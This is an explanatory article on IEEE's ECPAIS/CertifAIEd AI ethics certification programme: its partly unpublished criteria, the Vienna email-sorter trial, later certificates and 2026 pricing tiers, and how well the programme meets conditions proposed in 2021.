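IEEE published only Level 1 of each suite, which covers the broad factors on the diagrams. It describes this as a way to spread understanding of the criteria. The unpublished levels may contain precise tests and limits that make the general criteria stricter than they look, but outsiders can't check. A company can use Level 1 to prepare but can't work out its own score, which depends on the lower levels. A buyer can't tell exactly what a certified product has passed, and researchers can't study whether systems that meet the full criteria are less biased.

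IEEE doesn't give a reason for withholding the rest. It may want to protect material that it uses in a paid service, or to make the criteria harder to game. Under the licence, others may share the specifications for non-commercial purposes but may not distribute adapted versions, so a group of hospitals, for example, would need permission to publish its own profile.

Each specification carries a notice that it is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" and not a consensus document, and that its ideas are the authors' own views. IEEE also disclaims any warranty of accuracy or fitness for purpose. Small groups of volunteers wrote the criteria outside IEEE's open standards process, and members of the same programme reviewed them. Their agreement shows that a few informed people found the criteria reasonable, but AI developers, civil rights groups or regulators might not.

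The lighter process let the groups write criteria without waiting for P7003. As of September 2026, IEEE was still promoting product certification as an answer to the lack of any "generally accepted test or standard approach". By then it had published standards on transparency and bias, but neither is a pass-or-fail test for the ethics of a whole system.

IEEE acknowledges that the certification process can't cover every eventuality, and that changes in technology, culture, law and consumer expectations may make it less effective. The groups tried to anticipate such changes by discussing technologies that existed only as prototypes, but IEEE still expects the diagrams to need regular updates. In the accountability specification, IEEE warns that without periodic updates, a certification will become "progressively less effective" during its period of validity. IEEE doesn't discuss how often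 assessors might disagree, or how likely a system is to pass the assessment and still treat people unfairly.

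## From draft criteria to a certificate: trials, renaming and use

IEEE had finished the first three criteria suites by March 2020, but it didn't announce a certificate until November 2021. That certificate was for software that sorts a Viennese energy company's emails. By then ECPAIS had become CertifAIEd, and IEEE had added a fourth suite, on privacy.

### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

On 2 March 2020, IEEE (2020) announced that its experts had completed the suites on transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. It invited companies, governments and public bodies to join a second phase to apply the criteria in particular industries, develop proofs of concept or help work out how to implement them. IEEE also planned to launch a service that autumn, with consultation and a quality mark for organisations that wanted to demonstrate their due diligence.

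The service seems to have launched late. In May 2021, *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a survey of seven certification programmes and proposals, still described ECPAIS as under development. IEEE had not yet decided whether an auditor would check applications. No exact opening date is on record, but the first certificate came about a year after the planned launch.

IEEE probably changed the name between May 2021, when the survey used the old one, and November 2021, when IEEE announced the certificate under the new one. The old name stayed in use for years. Wiener Stadtwerke, which received the first certificate, reported that its software met the ECPAIS specifications, and in 2024 Hessami was still advertising training for "ECPAIS Accredited" assessors.

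### AuroraAI in Finland

In an interview for Emerj's *AI Ethics at the IEEE*, Karachalios, the head of IEEE SA, described the governments of Finland, Vienna and New York City as the programme's first customers, or "more like partners". Finland's project was AuroraAI, a planned network of AI systems and other applications that would work together to offer people services at particular points in their lives. The first version was to cover moving to a place of study, developing new skills, and the well-being of children and parents when family relationships change.

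The Finnish Ministry of Finance, a founding member of ECPAIS, coordinated AuroraAI. Karachalios expected every algorithmic system to have an identity, a description and certification, and said the Finns were working with ECPAIS on this. But AuroraAI's preliminary study ran from September 2018 to February 2019, a year before the criteria were ready, so it can't have tested them. Emerj calls the project a pilot but reports only plans. It describes no assessment of any AuroraAI system and gives no details of New York's part.

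An assessment would also have raised a question of independence, because Haataja would have been on both sides of it through her positions at ECPAIS and in the national programme behind AuroraAI.

### The email sorter in Vienna

The trial in Vienna is much better documented. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, described it in IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*. Wiener Stadtwerke is a city-owned group that provides public transport, energy, parking and cemeteries. Its subsidiary Wien Energie receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Staff used to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories. Each email took less than 30 seconds, but together they took up one person's whole working day.

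Wiener Stadtwerke started a project in 2019 to automate this step, using several hundred thousand emails that staff had already categorised. The software only chooses the category. A person still reads every email, decides what to do and replies to the customer.

Five IEEE experts examined the system. Wiener Stadtwerke first explained the system's design, training data and effects on staff and customers. The experts then rated how likely the system was to undermine each of 26 ethical values, such as dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. They concluded that the overall risk was low and that accountability was the most relevant suite. They did not assess the system against the other three.

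Because the risk was low, Wiener Stadtwerke had to address only part of the accountability suite, but this still came to 43 criteria. The criteria covered technical matters, such as error analysis and reducing false positives, and organisational ones, such as human authority and avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". They presumably come from the more detailed levels of the suite, which IEEE has not published.

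For each criterion, Wiener Stadtwerke supplied evidence such as screenshots, software details, meeting minutes and descriptions of people's roles. It compiled this into a 150-page "Case for Ethics", a document in which an applicant argues that its system meets the criteria. *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022) includes the comment "Einiges an Arbeit" (quite a bit of work) on a slide listing the steps. The experts gave feedback on every criterion and confirmed that the case justified certification.

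This account shows other applicants that a company can complete the process, what records it needs and how much paperwork even a low-risk system involves. But everyone who reported on the trial had a stake in its success. Schabus worked for the applicant and had praised ECPAIS in the March 2020 announcement, the City of Vienna was a founding member, and IEEE wrote the criteria, chose which ones to apply and judged the result.

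The trial also can't show whether the assessment would catch a bad system, because it covered only one system, which passed. Schabus doesn't report how often the software chose the wrong category, which criteria it met least well or what the company changed after the feedback. Schabus's conclusion that the process protects "affected individuals and society at large" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. In a comment under the article, a reader considering the framework asked for the full report and the lists of values and criteria.

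The publicity suggested a broader assessment than the one carried out. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) called the city the first in the world to earn the mark, although the assessment covered one email sorter at one city-owned company. Peter Weinelt, the deputy director general quoted in the announcement, linked the certificate to data protection, and Wiener Stadtwerke said ECPAIS was meant to ensure "transparency, privacy and more". The experts had used only the accountability suite, but customers could easily conclude that they had applied the privacy criteria too.

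### The privacy and governance suites

The privacy suite was available by the time Vienna received its certificate. Hessami lists seven drivers and five inhibitors for it. Several of the drivers, such as organisational governance and human oversight, also appear in the older suites. Decommissioning is new, presumably because personal data can outlast the system that collected it. The inhibitors include accidental and malicious exposure of data, and "authoritarian and compulsory pressures". IEEE has also published a use case on the transparency, accountability and privacy of contact tracing, which uses people's phones to track their exposure to an infectious disease.

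A fifth suite, on responsible governance, has eight drivers and five inhibitors. Some, such as continuing oversight and redress, are close to the existing criteria. Others are much broader, including "nurturance", sustainable reinvestment, partisanship and a poor public mandate. "Fiduciary norms" is also an inhibitor, presumably because a duty to protect owners' financial interests can conflict with the public interest. It is unclear what evidence on partisanship an assessor could ask a small software company for.

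Hessami reported in July 2024 that the programme had added this suite. But IEEE listed only transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy as available for certification in May 2024, and it listed the same four in 2026. Governance seems to be a specification that applicants still can't choose.

### How an applicant gets a certificate

IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification* sets out four steps:

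1. **Enquiry.** The applicant and an IEEE Authorized Assessor agree on the product, the scope of the assessment, the budget, the timetable and the people who will take part.
2. **Ethical profiling.** They agree on which values the product affects and how strongly. This determines the product's risk level and the suites that apply.
3. **Assessment.** The assessor provides the criteria, explains the requirements and comments on the applicant's evidence. The applicant then submits a Case for Ethics.
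4. **Certification and mark.** An IEEE Authorized Certifier independently reviews the case and writes a report. If the product meets the criteria, the certifier issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the product to a registry.

The certifier's review is an important safeguard because the assessor both helps the applicant and assesses the product. But the certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and related material, and IEEE doesn't mention any separate testing of the product. The applicant also has a say in the risk profile, and would have less work to do if the assessor agreed that its product was low-risk.

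IEEE intends to leave most of this work to partners. In May 2024, when it described the programme as still in a "ramp up stage", IEEE SA planned to license its criteria and training materials to partners, who would set their own prices. IEEE would maintain the materials and the registers of trainers, assessors and partner organisations. A partner may offer both training and assessment, but IEEE says it should keep the two separate. Prospective Authorized Assessors took a four- to five-day course, passed an exam and submitted a "Case for Competence" for IEEE to evaluate.

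The German testing company TÜV SÜD is one outside certifier. According to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024), it issued its first CertifAIEd certificate to Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose AI automates customs clearance. The process took roughly a year and ended in summer 2024. Philipp Coution, TÜV SÜD's head of AI quality, carried out the audit, whose criteria included accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency.

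Digicust's co-founder Ahmad Haj Mosa said that the certificate ensured the company's products were "in line with the applicable safety standards". That description was too broad, even though Digicust had just spent a year on the process, because safety isn't one of CertifAIEd's four topics. Euro Security also reports that the criteria came from the standard IEEE 7000-2021, but this is unlikely for the original suites, which IEEE had completed more than a year before it published the standard.

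### What IEEE offers in 2026

IEEE now has separate certificates for products and professionals, according to *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* in the trade publication ADMIN Magazine. In 2026, IEEE also introduced a cheaper option that lets a product carry an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo without full certification.

| | Professional certification | "Assessed with" logo | Product certification |
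|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A person | A product | A product |
| Main requirement | A year's work experience with AI, a course and an exam | A basic review by a licensed assessor | A full assessment and an independent review |
| Price | $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for others, with self-study | $499 a year for the listing | Depends on size and scope |
| Validity | Three years | Annual listing fee | Not stated on IEEE's programme pages |

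The professional certificate is for people who develop AI systems and for human resources staff, insurance underwriters, lawyers and policymakers who deal with them. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Professional Certification* lists the prices of the exam and the self-study course, which add up to the totals in the table. Retaking the exam costs $299, and training partners set their own prices for live online courses. In Europe, according to IEEE, training typically costs 1,083 euros and takes three months.

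To assess products for the new logo, a professional with this certificate also has to pass a master-level assessor course and buy an annual licence, which costs new lead assessors $999. The assessor then reviews a product and submits the result to a registry on the company's behalf. IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* states that such a review doesn't meet the requirements for certification, and it doesn't list an independent certifier among the steps. A company can later pay $2,999, less the listing fee, to upgrade to a full certificate.

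The new option gives small companies a cheaper way to start. But the two labels have similar names, and many buyers won't know that "assessed with CertifAIEd" means less than "CertifAIEd".

IEEE promotes product certification partly as preparation for regulation such as the EU's AI Act. ADMIN Magazine quotes IEEE as saying that the certification assesses whether a product "continuously aligns" with the principles of such laws. That is a strong claim for an assessment that ends when the certifier issues the certificate. Neppel and colleagues noted that the Act also relies on European standards to specify its requirements in detail, and the CertifAIEd criteria are not standards of any kind. A certificate may help a company organise its evidence, but it doesn't prove that the company complies with the law.

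IEEE publishes a register of about 195 certified professionals, 20 of whom have a further credential, such as lead assessor. It also links to a registry of certified products but gives no total on its programme pages. IEEE still uses Vienna as its main example, five years after that certificate was issued.

### The conditions set out in 2021

Cihon and colleagues offered an outside view of ECPAIS before the first certificate was issued. Their survey, based on public documents and three interviews with certification organisations, distinguished two ways certification can fail. An applicant may receive a certificate without meeting the criteria, or may meet the criteria without achieving the programme's purpose. They didn't judge ECPAIS because it was unfinished, but they listed what it would probably need.

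Cihon and colleagues wanted the programme either to create consumer demand or to require an audit, so that companies would have a reason to change their practices and not just their marketing. IEEE has since introduced an independent review, which partly meets this condition. But they also advised certifiers in general to gather their own evidence and to reassess products continuously. CertifAIEd relies mainly on documents from the applicant, and IEEE's four steps include no later checks. There is little public evidence of consumer demand.

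They also recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias. IEEE describes only one CertifAIEd mark, and Vienna earned it for accountability alone. The certificate may name the suite, but a customer who sees only the mark can't tell which topics the assessors covered. Naming the topics on the mark would be a simple way to prevent the confusion over privacy in Vienna.

The programme does better on attention to context. In Vienna, the experts considered concrete scenarios in which the email sorter might undermine each value. An applicant's risk profile still determines which criteria apply.

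Cihon and colleagues also worried that IEEE lacked expertise in certification, because as far as they knew it had never run a certification programme for whole systems. IEEE has since carried out an assessment with its own experts, trained others and brought in TÜV SÜD, whose main business is testing and certification. It has therefore acquired much of that expertise, though partly from outside.

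Finally, they thought the programme needed **an enthusiastic audience** to launch successfully. The most visible audience today is professionals, but Cihon and colleagues rated certifying professionals lowest among the kinds of certification. They argued that knowledge of AI ethics quickly becomes outdated and that certifying individuals is unlikely to guarantee good results. IEEE limits the first problem by making professionals renew their certificates after three years and by offering further courses. The second is harder to solve, because a person can pass the exam and then work for a company that ignores their advice.
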